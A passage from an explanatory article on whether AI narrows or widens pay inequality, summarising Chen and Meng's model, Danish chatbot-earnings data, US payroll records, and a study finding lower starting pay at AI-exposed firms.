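*When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026) presents a model in which AI can increase inequality even as it makes workers' performance more equal. If almost anyone can produce a good market report, being good at writing reports earns less of a premium. Things that AI can't copy, such as a company's private data, computing power or established customers, become more valuable. Ownership of these assets is more concentrated than skill, so inequality can rise.

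Their model assumes that AI adds the same amount to everyone's work on a task:

output = output from the worker's own skill + AI's contribution

If two workers produce 4 and 8 reports and AI adds 4 to each, they produce 8 and 12. The stronger worker still produces four more reports, but that is now 1.5 times as many as the weaker worker instead of twice as many. The customer support results fit this assumption of equal gains poorly, although Chen and Meng argue that they fit it. The strongest workers gained almost nothing, rather than as much as the weakest, so the gap on that task narrowed more than equal gains would imply.

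In the model, whether overall inequality rises depends on who controls the technology. If every company can buy the same AI, it gives none of them much of an advantage. If a few companies own the best AI, their profits grow, and their employees' wages grow too if the companies share those profits. Two people who do the same job equally well could then earn very different amounts because one works for a company with better AI.

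Chen and Meng don't predict whether inequality will rise or fall, and describe their contribution as "the mechanism not a verdict on the sign". When they fitted their model to data, the direction depended heavily on the change in inequality they had set the model to match.

The model also predicts that employers will demand more qualifications as it becomes harder to judge ability from finished work. The available evidence suggests the opposite. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2025), in *AI Is Already Eroding Wages*, found that new junior and mid-level employees at exposed American companies had become less educated on average. But they measured the education of the people hired, not the qualifications employers asked for, which could have been higher.

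### What has happened to pay?

The most direct evidence on AI users' pay comes from Denmark. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar people who had neither used chatbots nor been encouraged to. Users without encouragement earned about 4% more. But these differences existed before ChatGPT and didn't grow after its release.

Using monthly tax records up to December 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that chatbots had no effect on users' earnings or hours, and rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Even people who used chatbots every day, or said they saved more than an hour a day, had no measurable gains. Fixed pay scales don't seem to be the whole explanation, since there was also no clear effect among marketers and software developers, who negotiate their own pay. Some workers may have overestimated the benefits, and others may have been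 content with easier work at the same salary.

This comparison would miss any change that affected users and non-users equally, and an average effect of zero doesn't show whether pay became more equal among the users. The records also end two years after ChatGPT's release, before agents could do much of the work they do now.

The American payroll records run to June 2026 and also show little change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations, for both young and older workers. Young recruits' starting pay had no clear link with exposure. However, base pay excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in some of the best-paid and most exposed jobs. If a company rewarded its best AI users with bonuses, these figures would not change.

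Azar and colleagues found a larger effect. After ChatGPT's release, starting pay at exposed American companies fell by 4.5% relative to the least exposed fifth. It fell by 6.3% for juniors and 5.9% for mid-level workers, while seniors' starting pay held steady or rose. If a junior used to start on $60,000 and a senior on $120,000, a 6.3% fall for the junior would widen the gap from $60,000 to nearly $64,000.

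This result is less trustworthy than the payroll records for two reasons. First, the researchers took starting pay from job adverts, visa paperwork and workers' own reports where they could, and estimated the rest with a statistical model. They did find similar declines in government wage data. Second, the new recruits were also less educated, so companies may have been hiring different people instead of paying the same kind of person less.

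None of these studies measured how well individuals performed, so they can't show whether pay became more equal where performance did. Researchers could find out by spending several years following the pay of workers in a randomised trial, such as the one at Alibaba. They would also need to include the people the company stopped hiring. Until then, the claims that easier entry will hold down professional pay, or that owners will take most of the gains, rest mainly on models.
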